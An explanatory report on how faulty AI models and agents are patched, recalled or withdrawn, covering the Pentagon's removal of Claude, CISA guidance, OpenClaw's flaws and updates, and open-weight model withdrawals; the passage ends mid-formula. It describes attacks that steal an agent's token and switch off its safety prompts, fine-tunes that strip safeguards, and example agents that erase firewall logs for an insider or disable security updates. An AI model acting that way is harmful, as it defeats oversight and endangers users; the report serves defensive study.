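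In Malomgré and Simoens's example, a patient reports a possible side effect, and a clinician asks the hospital's assistant to draft a reply about whether to keep taking the drug. The hospital has verified few replies of this type, so *u*ₐ is above its threshold and the draft goes to review. When reviewers confirm a failure, the hospital can send a small signed update with a correction to the Oracle, a new threshold or a fuller record of what people have checked. It can release the update in stages and roll it back. The update changes ψ, the part of the harness that can block an operation, and leaves the model M as it was.

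Such a patch can block a bad action but cannot improve what the model produces. If the assistant often drafts wrong advice, the hospital will send fewer wrong messages but its staff will have more to review. The checker can also become less reliable when the model it checks changes, so Malomgré and Simoens recommend monitoring how the two work together. They have run the design in two demonstration scenarios but acknowledge that they don't yet have empirical evidence for all its intended uses.

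### Installations the developer cannot reach

The lawsuit over Claude produced an unusually detailed record of what a developer can do after installing a model on a customer's systems. US national security agencies have accessed a version called Claude Gov through Anthropic's partner companies since March 2025. In a 2 March 2026 memo, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, argued that Anthropic could try to disable the model or alter its behaviour during military operations.

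Anthropic presented evidence that it has no technical means of accessing, changing or shutting down copies of its model after handing them over, and the government did not rebut that evidence.

Anthropic also has few ways to learn that something has gone wrong. It cannot see the department's prompts. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. Anthropic's limits on the department's use of the model exist only in contracts. If the model develops a pattern of dangerous mistakes, Anthropic depends on the department to notice and report it.

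Some customers want models that the vendor cannot switch off remotely, because a vendor that can switch off a faulty model can also switch off one that soldiers are relying on, by mistake or in a dispute. When a federal appeals court ruled for the Pentagon, its majority cited the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Restrictions trained into a model could cause such a failure even if nobody outside can access the model.

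When work cannot safely stop, it is reasonable to give the customer the off switch. But safety then depends on the customer's willingness to use it, and a faulty agent may harm people other than the customer. A developer that gives up remote control should at least agree with the customer in advance on how each will report faults and how quickly the customer must install a fix or stop using the model.

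### Removing Claude from the US government

The US government's removal of Claude in 2026 is a rare case that shows how long a large organisation takes to withdraw a model it depends on. The cause was a contract dispute, not a technical fault. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, while the Pentagon demanded permission for all lawful uses.

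On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department. Within hours, the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, a service it offers to other agencies. The Treasury had removed the models from its systems by the end of the following week, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended its access on 3 March.

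The military took much longer:

- 5 March: The Pentagon's chief information officer gives all parts of the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which sets a deadline of 1 September.
- 17 March: Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, expects it to take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).
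- 10 September: Michael estimates that about 90% of the move away from Claude on classified systems is complete. He expects the rest by the end of the month, and adds that Maven, a military system supplied by the software company Palantir, switched "months ago". Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported his remarks.
- 13 October: Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, quotes Palantir's technology chief as saying that the replacement is complete and had no operational impact.

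Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) reported on 20 October that the Pentagon had finished moving off Claude more than a month after its deadline. Nobody explained the delay. An official's spoken estimate that 90% of the work had moved does not show how many copies were still running, but the department had still not finished 195 days after the president's order.

The difference between the agencies comes partly from what they had to do. An agency can block a website or cancel an account in minutes if its staff can manage without the tool. The Pentagon needed replacements to keep its systems working. According to Scientific American, the department had to remove each integration separately, and any replacement had to pass strict security reviews before running on a classified system. The article quotes one expert who said that even installing Microsoft Office there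 "takes months and months and months".

Blocking staff access also does not affect some copies. Defence contractors had built Claude into products and services they supplied to the government, and the State Department also told its staff to remove Anthropic as a subcontractor. On 2 March, three days after the order, the Department of Health and Human Services was still telling employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". An organisation that keeps a current list of where it uses each model could start removing one sooner.

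The Pentagon's roughly seven months may overstate the delay in a real emergency. If officials had believed Claude was about to cause serious harm, they could have switched it off and accepted the loss. But other conditions favoured a quick replacement. The order came from the president, Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with the transition, and rival companies had capable models ready. A developer asking its customers to stop using a faulty model would have less authority than the president.

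Michael conceded that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, a lesson that applies to faults as well as disputes. A customer that has already tested a second model in the same system can withdraw the first without losing the service. The second model also needs testing and patching, but that extra work is reasonable for an agent that must keep running.

The government kept some ties with Anthropic. News reports in the court record indicate that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, around April. The courts have disagreed about the order. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reported that on 27 August, the district court found most of the government's measures unlawful and barred their enforcement. On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion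 of Anthropic by two votes to one, in a separate case under another law. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, which remained open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Planning to reverse what an agent does

Governments have begun to advise organisations to plan how to withdraw an agent before they deploy it. On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, joint guidance with the NSA and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In it, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency gains, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This is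 a much narrower role than the one the Pentagon had given Claude.

The agencies apply reversibility both to the agent and to its actions. Developers should keep earlier versions so that they can return an agent to known good behaviour. Operators should increase the agent's autonomy in steps, and reduce its autonomy and access if it fails. They should also rate each type of action by its likely impact and by how easily they can undo it. A person should approve actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting critical records, before the agent takes them, and the agent should have no influence over when it needs approval.

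Other recommendations would help an organisation find the copies it has to fix. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity in a trusted register, which staff regularly compare with the agents actually running. Agents should also prove that they are running the expected, unmodified code. The agencies also advise limiting agents to approved versions of tools and rechecking those versions regularly, which seems better than pinning versions without reviewing them.

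Agents that install updates need particular care. In one of the guidance's scenarios, an organisation gives an update agent broad permission to write to company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. In another example, an agent whose goal is to keep a system running might disable security updates because they require a restart.

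The guidance is advice, and it sets no deadline for repairing an agent.

### Three days to install a patch

US civilian agencies do have deadlines for fixing security flaws in general. On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires agencies to repair the most dangerous flaws quickly and lets them defer less urgent ones. Agencies must consider whether the system is open to the internet, whether attackers are known to be exploiting the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and whether it would give them partial or total control.

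If a flaw meets all four conditions, including total control, the agency has three days to fix it. It must also check for signs that someone has already broken in, because a patch does not remove an intruder. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt this timetable. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, will make its matching rules mandatory by the same date. CISA partly attributes the shorter deadlines to AI, which helps people find more flaws and exploit them sooner, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

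The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It points out that the three-day limit assumes a patch exists, and that CISA's guidance does not cover flaws without one. Agencies that would have severe difficulty installing a particular patch can contact CISA.

The directive suits some parts of an agent better than others. If a flaw is in the program that runs the agent's tools, CISA can list it in its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities and agencies can install a patch. A model's tendency to follow hidden instructions is harder to handle this way, because retraining may only make the attack less likely to succeed. If the repair requires a new model, three days may be too short for the customer to repeat the tests it ran before pinning the old one.

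Installing a patch too quickly is also risky. A rushed update can break an agent's connection to another system or remove a safeguard that nobody had time to retest. The customer may then lose a service that was still working despite the flaw.

An organisation can often reduce the danger before it has a tested patch. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert about attackers who use AI agents, advises organisations that cannot patch immediately to consider taking the system out of use or adding other protections. It also tells them to decide who may take emergency measures, and to approve and test those measures, before an incident. The customer could prepare a mode in which a pinned agent can still read and draft but cannot send, pay or delete. Staff could switch to that mode on the first day and use the remaining time to test the new version.

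## Locally run agents: getting users to install an update

A binding directive requires US agencies to meet CISA's three-day limit, but nobody can set such a limit for a person who runs an agent on an old laptop at home. The agent's developers may not know the laptop exists.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine, has an unusually full public record of how fixes reach its users. Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it as Clawdbot in November 2025. The project became Moltbot and then OpenClaw in the last week of January 2026, after Anthropic raised trademark concerns about the first name. Users install it on a computer or rented server, connect it to a language model and send it instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram. By 3 March it was the most-starred software project on GitHub, according to Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) in *ASTELD*.

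Users are responsible for updating the agent software, whether the model runs on a provider's servers or from locally stored weights, and faults in that software can be serious. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* that every part of such an agent runs with the full privileges of the user who started it, so no internal barrier stops a fault in one part from affecting the others.

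### From a private report to a restart

A repair often starts when a researcher privately reports a flaw to the maintainers, the developers who look after the project. They write a fix, release a new version and publish an advisory, which describes the flaw and lists the affected versions. This order protects users who update promptly, but attackers can also read the advisory and target copies that still run an affected version.

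The maintainers control the release itself. Under OpenClaw's *Release policy*, they normally put a new version on a beta channel and move it to the stable channel after testing. They sign each release so that others can verify its origin. They never replace a published version, so every fix gets a new version number.

Most users then get the new version through npm, a package manager that downloads and installs software from a public registry. According to OpenClaw's *Release channels*, npm's "latest" label points to the current stable version, and the maintainers move it when they release a new one. This doesn't update existing installations. Their owners have to run an update command or have automatic updates turned on, and the program then has to restart, because a running copy keeps executing the old code. The phone and desktop apps may come out later than the main program.

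### What the update settings do

OpenClaw does not update automatically by default. Its *Automatic updates* describes what happens on the stable channel when a user turns the feature on. The program first waits for a built-in period, which varies between machines so that they don't all update together. It then lets the agent finish its current work and starts a one-minute countdown. If the agent is still busy after 15 minutes, the update goes ahead. The user can postpone the update once, by an hour.

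All this works only if OpenClaw runs as a background service that can restart itself. A copy started by hand in a terminal can display a notice about the new version, but it keeps running the old one. Users can also turn off update checks completely.

In mid-2026 the project added "extended-stable" releases for people who want fewer changes. The first, 2026.6.33, is version 2026.6.11 with security and reliability fixes from later releases. According to OpenClaw's *On the Road to LTS*, the maintainers support each of these releases for at least a month, until the next one comes out. The project does not yet offer long-term support (LTS), which in other software often lasts for years.

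Extended-stable releases never install automatically, even for users who have turned on automatic updates. A cautious user who picks this channel has to install each fix by hand, then move to a new release about a month later to keep receiving fixes.

### CVE-2026-25253

The best-known OpenClaw flaw is catalogued as CVE-2026-25253. Users manage their agent through a control page in a web browser. A link could set which server this page connected to, and the page would connect without the user's confirmation and send the token that identified the user. An attacker who got someone to open a malicious link could collect the token, then use it to switch off the agent's safety prompts and run commands on the victim's computer. Limiting OpenClaw to connections from the same machine did not prevent this, because the victim's own browser made the outgoing connection.

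Version 2026.1.29 made the page ask the user to confirm a new server address. Admin By Request, a security vendor, says the version came out on 29 January 2026, less than 24 hours after the first report. The release was as fast as most repairs to hosted assistants, but users still had to install it.

Accounts differ on when the flaw became public. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) gives 3 February, the date of a SecurityWeek article, as the first public disclosure. But *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), by depthfirst, the security company that found the flaw, is dated 1 February and includes a working attack. The formal advisory followed late on 2 February. Users therefore had about three days to update before the attack was published, with little reason to hurry.

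The renaming may also have caused confusion. The GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw/Clawdbot has 1-Click RCE via Authentication Token Exfiltration From gatewayUrl* (2026) lists the affected package as "clawdbot", a name the project had dropped a week earlier. Someone searching for affected packages under the new name could miss the advisory.

SonicWall, another security company, notes that the confirmation step added by the repair deters one-click attacks because the user has to act, but a user can still approve a malicious address. On 26 February the maintainers released version 2026.2.25 to fix a related flaw that the firm Oasis Security had found, so users who had updated in January needed to update again four weeks later.

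Updating does not undo an earlier attack, so both depthfirst and the university advise users who may have exposed a token to replace it. The university also suggests checking the logs for unauthorised changes to settings. An attacker may have turned off the safety prompts, and the update would not necessarily turn them back on.

### What the scans counted

Several security companies scanned the internet for OpenClaw's control page. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* gives the most widely quoted result, from SecurityScorecard, which found control pages at 28,663 internet addresses in 76 countries. Of the OpenClaw copies it found, 12,812 were open to remote takeover. Version 2026.1.29 fixed the three serious flaws that Techzine lists, but most of the copies were running older versions.

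Other counts ranged from under 20,000 to over 135,000. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* and *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) both searched for the page's title. *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* (Cruz) added up the distinct copies from 13 days of scans. *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) reported a later SecurityScorecard figure. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) used Censys data from the end of March.

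| Source | Date in 2026 | What it counted | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | Pages with one of the two older titles | 21,639 |
| *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* | 3 February | Pages with any of the three titles | About 17,500 |
| Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | All distinct copies seen on the default port | Over 30,000 |
| Techzine | Early February | Pages with OpenClaw's icon | 40,214 |
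| Constantinescu | 12 February | Copies reachable from the internet | Over 135,000 |
| CyberDesserts | 31 March | Copies that Censys's software recognised on four ports | 63,070 |

Some of the variation is real growth. Censys watched the number rise from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week. Much of it comes from how the copies were counted. SecurityScorecard found 24,034 copies when it searched by title and 40,214 by the time it had searched by icon. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* found only 47% of copies on OpenClaw's default port (a port is a numbered connection point on a computer), so a scan of that port alone would miss about half. Constantinescu describes 135,000 as a sharp jump from counts reported the same day, which suggests a change in what the scanners could recognise more than a rush of new users.

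Even the share of vulnerable copies is uncertain. Techzine's figures imply 45%, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported 63%, and SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports 35.4%. All three come from the same team's research and presumably use different totals or dates.

None of these scans can detect copies that accept connections only from their own machine, which is how most users run OpenClaw, according to depthfirst, or copies that owners reach through a private tunnel. CVE-2026-25253 affected the local-only copies too, so the 12,812 copies may be a small part of the total that needed the repair. However, Censys found that most of the copies it could reach still required a token, so a visible copy was not necessarily open to everyone.

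The scans mostly find rented servers. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* found that 98.6% of a sample of 2,500 addresses were on commercial hosting services. Hosting companies know who their customers are and could warn them, which OpenClaw's maintainers generally cannot do.

### Why nobody knows how many users updated

The most useful figure would be the share of existing copies that had installed the repair after one day, one week and one month. No published study seems to have measured it. Scans taken on different dates can't supply it, because the number of visible vulnerable copies changes for several reasons at once:

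V₁ = V₀ − p − h + n

Here V₀ and V₁ are the vulnerable copies visible in the first and second scans, p is the number that users patched or removed, h is the number they hid from the internet without patching, and n is the number of newly visible vulnerable copies. Suppose the first scan finds 20,000. Users then patch 8,000 and hide 4,000, while newcomers put 6,000 outdated copies online. The second scan finds 14,000, which would suggest that users had patched 30% of the original copies, although they had patched 40%.

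Both complications occurred with OpenClaw. Cruz found that people were still putting new copies of Moltbot online after the project was renamed OpenClaw, and could not explain why. SecurityScorecard observed that exposure usually falls after the first scan for a vulnerability, but OpenClaw's kept growing as more people adopted the agent. CyberDesserts later calculated a 53% drop from the February peak of 135,000 to 63,070 on 31 March. Some owners had probably patched the agent, but others had closed the port without updating it.

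On 3 February, 91% of the pages in *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* still had the title Clawdbot or Moltbot. The project took the name OpenClaw at about the same time as the flaw was fixed, so most of those copies were probably unpatched five days after the fix came out. This evidence is weak, partly because the analysis describes the flaw incorrectly and treats the project's two earlier names as separate versions by other developers. The analysis also covers only the first few days.

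It may now be harder to measure from outside how many users have updated. Before version 2026.3.31, OpenClaw's control page showed its version number to outsiders, so researchers could see who had patched. GCVE's *OpenClaw < 2026.3.31* (2026) lists this as a vulnerability because attackers could use the number to pick targets. OpenClaw's daily update check could provide a better measure if it reports the installed version, though only for users who leave it on.

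### Hundreds of repairs

CVE-2026-25253 was one of many flaws. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 470 advisories for OpenClaw from 31 January to 15 April 2026, about six a day. They came in three waves that began with a coordinated audit of the code. About half concerned either the gateway, which connects all the other parts of the program, or the channels that bring in chat messages.

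A high count partly reflects how many people were looking for flaws, and one release can fix dozens of them. But at that rate, someone who updated once a month would fall more than 180 advisories behind between updates. No ordinary user could read them all and decide which mattered.

The flaws also resemble one another. Zhang and colleagues wrote detection rules based on 229 of the earlier advisories and tested them on 217 later ones. With one analysis tool, CodeQL, the new rules found 75% of the later flaws, while the tool's standard security rules found 14%. In a preliminary check of live code, the new rules also raised many alarms that people had to review by hand. If the same kinds of mistake keep appearing, users will probably need frequent updates for some time.

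### Malicious skills and forks

An update to OpenClaw repairs the program but not necessarily the skills a user has added. Many of these come from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry. Li and colleagues report that Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 (about 12%) in its first audit, and that the total later reached 1,184. MITRE (2026), a US research organisation, describes a demonstration in which a researcher exploited weaknesses in the registry to make a poisoned skill look trustworthy. The skill passed 4,000 downloads within an hour.

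Deleting a malicious skill from the registry prevents new downloads there but does not remove copies already installed on users' machines, so it is not a recall. An agent that doesn't check for withdrawn skills can keep loading its copy until the user finds and removes it. The user may also have to replace any passwords that the skill has read.

A registry could go further and recall dangerous skills by publishing a signed list of them and having each agent automatically disable any skill on the list. Whoever controlled the list could also switch off harmless skills, so users would need to be able to see the list and challenge an entry.

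Checks before installation can reduce the number of skills and plugins that need removing later, but only if a failed check stops the installation. GCVE records that before version 2026.3.31, users could install a plugin even when its security scan had failed.

A fork is a separate version of a project that other developers make by copying its code and changing it. Li and colleagues classified more than 50 derivatives of OpenClaw. When OpenClaw's maintainers fix a flaw, the fix does not automatically reach a fork. The fork's developers have to notice the advisory, check whether their code has the same flaw and copy the fix across. If they have rewritten that part of the program, they may need to write their own fix. They then have to release a new version, which their users still have to install. A small team would struggle to do this for 470 advisories in 11 weeks.

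It is unclear how often forks of OpenClaw miss fixes. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) tested one variant, QClaw, and 113 of 205 attacks succeeded, including 86% of those aimed at credentials. The attacks could have succeeded because of missing fixes, weaknesses in OpenClaw's own design or changes that QClaw's developers made.

### Automatic updates or user control

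The University of Toronto's notice tells people to install version 2026.1.29 or later. It also gives advice that is in tension with this, telling them to disable automatic downloads for applications that update through npm and to review packages before applying them. The npm advice followed a series of attacks in late 2025, in which criminals took over npm developers' accounts and added malicious code to their packages.

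An attacker who took over OpenClaw's release process in this way could label a malicious version "latest". Every machine with automatic updates on the stable channel could then install it, and the attacker would gain whatever access each agent had. The maintainers could publish a clean version within hours, but a machine already under the attacker's control might never install it.

OpenClaw's maintainers have made its releases harder to tamper with. Their publication system rejects releases without a valid signature and stops if it detects known malware in the software that OpenClaw depends on. They also publish the exact plugin files that they tested. These measures would help less if an attacker stole a maintainer's signing and publishing credentials, or used malware that nobody had yet recognised. The built-in delay before automatic updates, like a soak period, gives people time to notice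 a bad release but also delays urgent fixes.

A legitimate release can also cause problems. OpenClaw's *v2026.9.1* had 281 contributors and included 1,186 pull requests (sets of proposed code changes). Someone who installs such a release for one security fix also gets all the other changes, any of which could break a task the agent has been doing reliably. Businesses pin model versions for the same reason.

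Automatic updates are still the better default for most people at home. They cannot realistically review six advisories a day, and a malicious release, though potentially disastrous, is much rarer than a known flaw on an outdated machine. The extended-stable channel would suit them because it delivers security fixes with relatively few other changes, but it is the only channel without automatic updates. The maintainers could offer automatic installation there, with a short delay and an easy way to restore the previous version. People who chose a local agent so that nobody else could change it would want to turn automatic installation off, and some of them would then miss the next urgent fix.

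## Open model weights: why a published model cannot be called back

An update to OpenClaw does not change the model. Users who run their agents on downloaded weights have to replace the weights too, and the model's developer may not know that these copies exist.

### Where the files go

Published weights are ordinary files. The larger version of VibeVoice, a speech model from Microsoft, takes up 17.6 gigabytes, according to AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, and would fit on a cheap memory stick. Anyone who has such a file can run it offline, give it to a friend or upload it to another site as a "mirror". *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, is downloaded over 3 million times a month from Hugging Face. Download counts are a poor guide to how many copies are running,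 because one company's servers may fetch the same file a hundred times and a single download can supply a thousand laptops.

The copies soon stop being identical. Some users compress the weights by storing each number less precisely, so the model fits on a cheaper graphics card. Others fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples, or merge it with another model. They often publish the results under new names, and other people build on those.

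According to Casper and colleagues, thousands of these descendants were made specifically to disable safeguards. Most people who want such a model don't need the skill to make one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that once a professional team has stripped a model's safeguards and published the result, ordinary users can download it.

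Researchers can partly trace these families. Casper and colleagues describe methods that reconstruct a model's ancestry from its weights alone, and statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. A developer could use them to work out which published descendants probably share a fault and warn their makers, but could not find copies on private machines this way.

### Corrections and inherited faults

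When a developer publishes a corrected version of a model, people who already have the old version keep it until they choose to replace it.

Fine-tuned descendants are harder to correct. If a hospital fine-tunes version 1 on its own records, the weights change from θ to θ + d. The developer's correction c produces version 1.1, with weights θ + c, but doesn't change the hospital's copy. The hospital's engineers could try adding c to get θ + d + c, but two changes made separately to the same weights may interfere with each other. It would be safer to repeat the fine-tuning on version 1.1, if they still have the training data and know what they did the first time. They would still have to check that the correction had survived, because fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can erode a model's safety training, as Tse and colleagues note.

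A correction may have to pass through several models. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) warns that the speech model inherits any biases and errors of Qwen2.5, the Alibaba model it is built on. If Alibaba corrected Qwen2.5, Microsoft would have to rebuild VibeVoice to include the correction, and anyone who had adapted VibeVoice would have to redo that work on the new version. Inherited flaws can also include weaknesses that attackers exploit and an ability to evade monitoring, according to Bengio and colleagues.

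### WizardLM-2, VibeVoice and Gemma

Bengio and colleagues found that nobody can roll back every existing copy of a published model, and the experience of Microsoft and Google supports this. Microsoft has twice tried to withdraw a published model, and Google has closed one way of accessing another.

| Model | What the company removed | What stayed available |
|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-2, April 2024 | The whole model, from GitHub and Hugging Face | Re-uploaded copies, a version on another company's servers, later descendants |
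| VibeVoice, September 2025 | The text-to-speech code and the larger model | The smaller model on Microsoft's own page; other people's copies of the rest |
| Gemma, November 2025 | Access through Google's AI Studio | Access through the API; the weights |

WizardLM-2 was online for only a few hours. Its developers, at Microsoft Research Asia, said they had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which checks a model for harmful output. Microsoft requires its Deployment Safety Board to approve each model before publication, according to a news report excerpted on Slashdot. Several people had downloaded and re-uploaded the files before Microsoft deleted them, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. At that point OctoAI, a hosting company, had just begun offering one version to its customers, and it later published toxicity results for that version.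 *WizardLM-2-7B-abliterated* (2024), a derivative modified to refuse fewer requests, appeared on 23 May.

Microsoft's VibeVoice can produce up to 90 minutes of conversation and imitate a person's voice from a short recording. On 5 September 2025, 11 days after its release, Microsoft announced that people had used it "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" and that it had removed the code. A user had uploaded a complete copy of the larger VibeVoice model the day before, and volunteers had kept the code in a fork. AEmotion Studio later put both in a mirror. Its own software downloads the model from there, so that software's users can still get the model, but from a different web address.

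AEmotion Studio states that Microsoft's protections survive in the mirror because they are "baked into the released weights". It lists these protections as a spoken disclaimer, an inaudible watermark and a log of users' requests. At least the log cannot be in the weights, since weights are only numbers and a log needs a program to keep it.

Google removed its Gemma family of open models from AI Studio, a website for trying out models, after US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented sexual assault allegations about her. The company said it had built Gemma for developers and researchers and never meant it to answer factual questions, according to Fortune (2025). Developers could still use Gemma through the API, according to a TechCrunch article reproduced by Senator Blackburn's office (2025). *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint* reports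 that they could also still download the weights. The removal was a reasonable way to keep casual users from mistaking Gemma for a reference work, but every copy of the model still had the same tendency to make things up.

### Why licences do not help much

Some developers publish weights under a licence that restricts their use. Bengio and colleagues give the example of BLOOM, a language model from the BigScience project. A licence could also require users to install the latest version, or reserve the developer's right to restrict a copy remotely. But the developer usually does not know who the users are, and a weight file has no built-in way to be disabled remotely or to report its use. A company with a public product and lawyers might still comply with such a clause. Someone running a private copy could ignore it, and the developer would probably never find out.

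A permissive licence can also protect the copies. Microsoft released VibeVoice under the MIT licence, which lets people copy and redistribute the material, and AEmotion Studio relies on that licence for its mirror. To object, Microsoft would have needed stricter terms from the start.

### Stolen weights

A hosted model is in much the same position if someone steals its weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025. Attackers later accessed some customers' datasets and incomplete model weights at Fireworks AI, a US company that stores models and data for its customers, according to 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*. The company discovered on 6 October 2026 that someone had misused its internal credentials, and first reported no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. On 24 October, attackers got into one of its development machines through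 a breach at a cloud supplier. The company disclosed the access to datasets and weights on 10 November.

Access does not prove that the attackers copied anything, and partial weights may be of little use to them. Fireworks AI revoked and replaced its credentials, which made the stolen ones useless, but there is no equivalent way to disable a stolen model.

A stolen copy of a closed model may also be more dangerous than a published model. Closed models are more capable on average, and their developers rely heavily on filters that run on the company's servers, so a stolen copy would run without them. Some security improvements could come quickly, but Bengio and colleagues expect securing buildings and hardware supply chains to take years.

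### Making the decision before release

Because a dangerous model cannot be taken back once it is published, Tse and colleagues want developers to do most of their safety work before release. The team comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. Under their framework, a developer should publish weights without restrictions only if the risk is broadly acceptable for both the model and the versions others may make from it, including maliciously fine-tuned ones. A capability that would be tolerable in a hosted model may therefore be too dangerous to publish.

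Instead of publishing the weights immediately or not at all, a developer can release a model in stages. Z.AI gave GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then offered wider access through its API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. GPT-4o's sycophancy became obvious within three days, so a short hosted period could catch a fault like that while the developer can still withdraw the model. It would not catch faults that appear only after people have adapted the model or put it in new software.

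A developer can also withhold a component. According to AEmotion Studio, Microsoft published a smaller VibeVoice model in December 2025 without the component needed to create new voices, so users are limited to 25 presets.

Tse and colleagues omit loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control, from their list of risks that open release makes worse, because they see no substantial evidence that open release worsens it. This seems too generous to open release. If a hosted model began to act against its users' wishes, the provider could shut it down, but a publisher could not shut down copies of a model that others had downloaded.

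### Removing knowledge from the training data

A model cannot output information it never learned, so O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested in *Deep Ignorance* whether filtering training data could create a safeguard that remains effective after release. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and filtered out text on biology that could help someone make a weapon. They used public exam questions on related topics, such as virology, as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

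Their filter works in two stages. A program first searches each document for terms on a blocklist and keeps the document if it finds fewer than two. It sends the others, about 8% of the main training set, to a small language model that checks whether the text is really about a dangerous topic. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and deleted every document with two or more blocklisted terms.

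The researchers also had to keep the models from using clues in the answer options to guess correctly. Always choosing the longest answer to the original questions gives a score of 46%, while random guessing among four options would give 25%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they hid the options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test and showed no noticeable loss of general knowledge.

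Then the researchers tried to put the knowledge back. They fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the missing kind of text, in about 10,000 steps (a step is one small adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples). The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added afterwards. They also did not regain the knowledge when fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text, which quickly defeated "circuit breaking", another safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. This matters for adapted versions of a model, since most people who make them are not trying to attack the model and would not notice that they had removed a safeguard.

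The protection failed when the researchers put a relevant abstract from a biology paper in the prompt: the filtered models then answered questions about it well. An agent with a search tool could find such a passage by itself. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text. The researchers reply that someone who can find the right passage could also read it without a model's help. That is a fair reply for a single fact, but it is less reassuring for a task that requires combining many papers. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of how much worse a model without the relevant knowledge is at such research.

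The ten-thousand-step attack took just 17 hours on two graphics processors, and Casper and colleagues estimate that attacks of thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars. Collecting suitable training text may be harder, but nobody has established how much that would slow an attacker down.

Later work supports the main result. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering out individual tokens instead of whole documents was ten times more robust to hostile fine-tuning than a leading "unlearning" method, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Rathi and Radford on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering suppressed the unwanted knowledge more strongly in the larger models.

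According to Casper and colleagues, filtering works for whole fields of scientific knowledge but does not lastingly change tendencies such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests. It would probably do little for an agent that obeys instructions hidden in a web page, because no particular body of knowledge causes that fault.

### Training a model to resist changes

Developers can also try to make a finished model hard to alter. Inventors of such methods often report that the methods withstand hostile fine-tuning on thousands of examples. But Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attack the same methods, even the best fail after several hundred steps of fine-tuning.

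*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes a method called PATCHER, which rehearses the attack during training. A simulated attacker fine-tunes the model on harmful examples for many steps, and the program records the total change in the weights, δ. It then adjusts the original weights θ to reduce

α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ)

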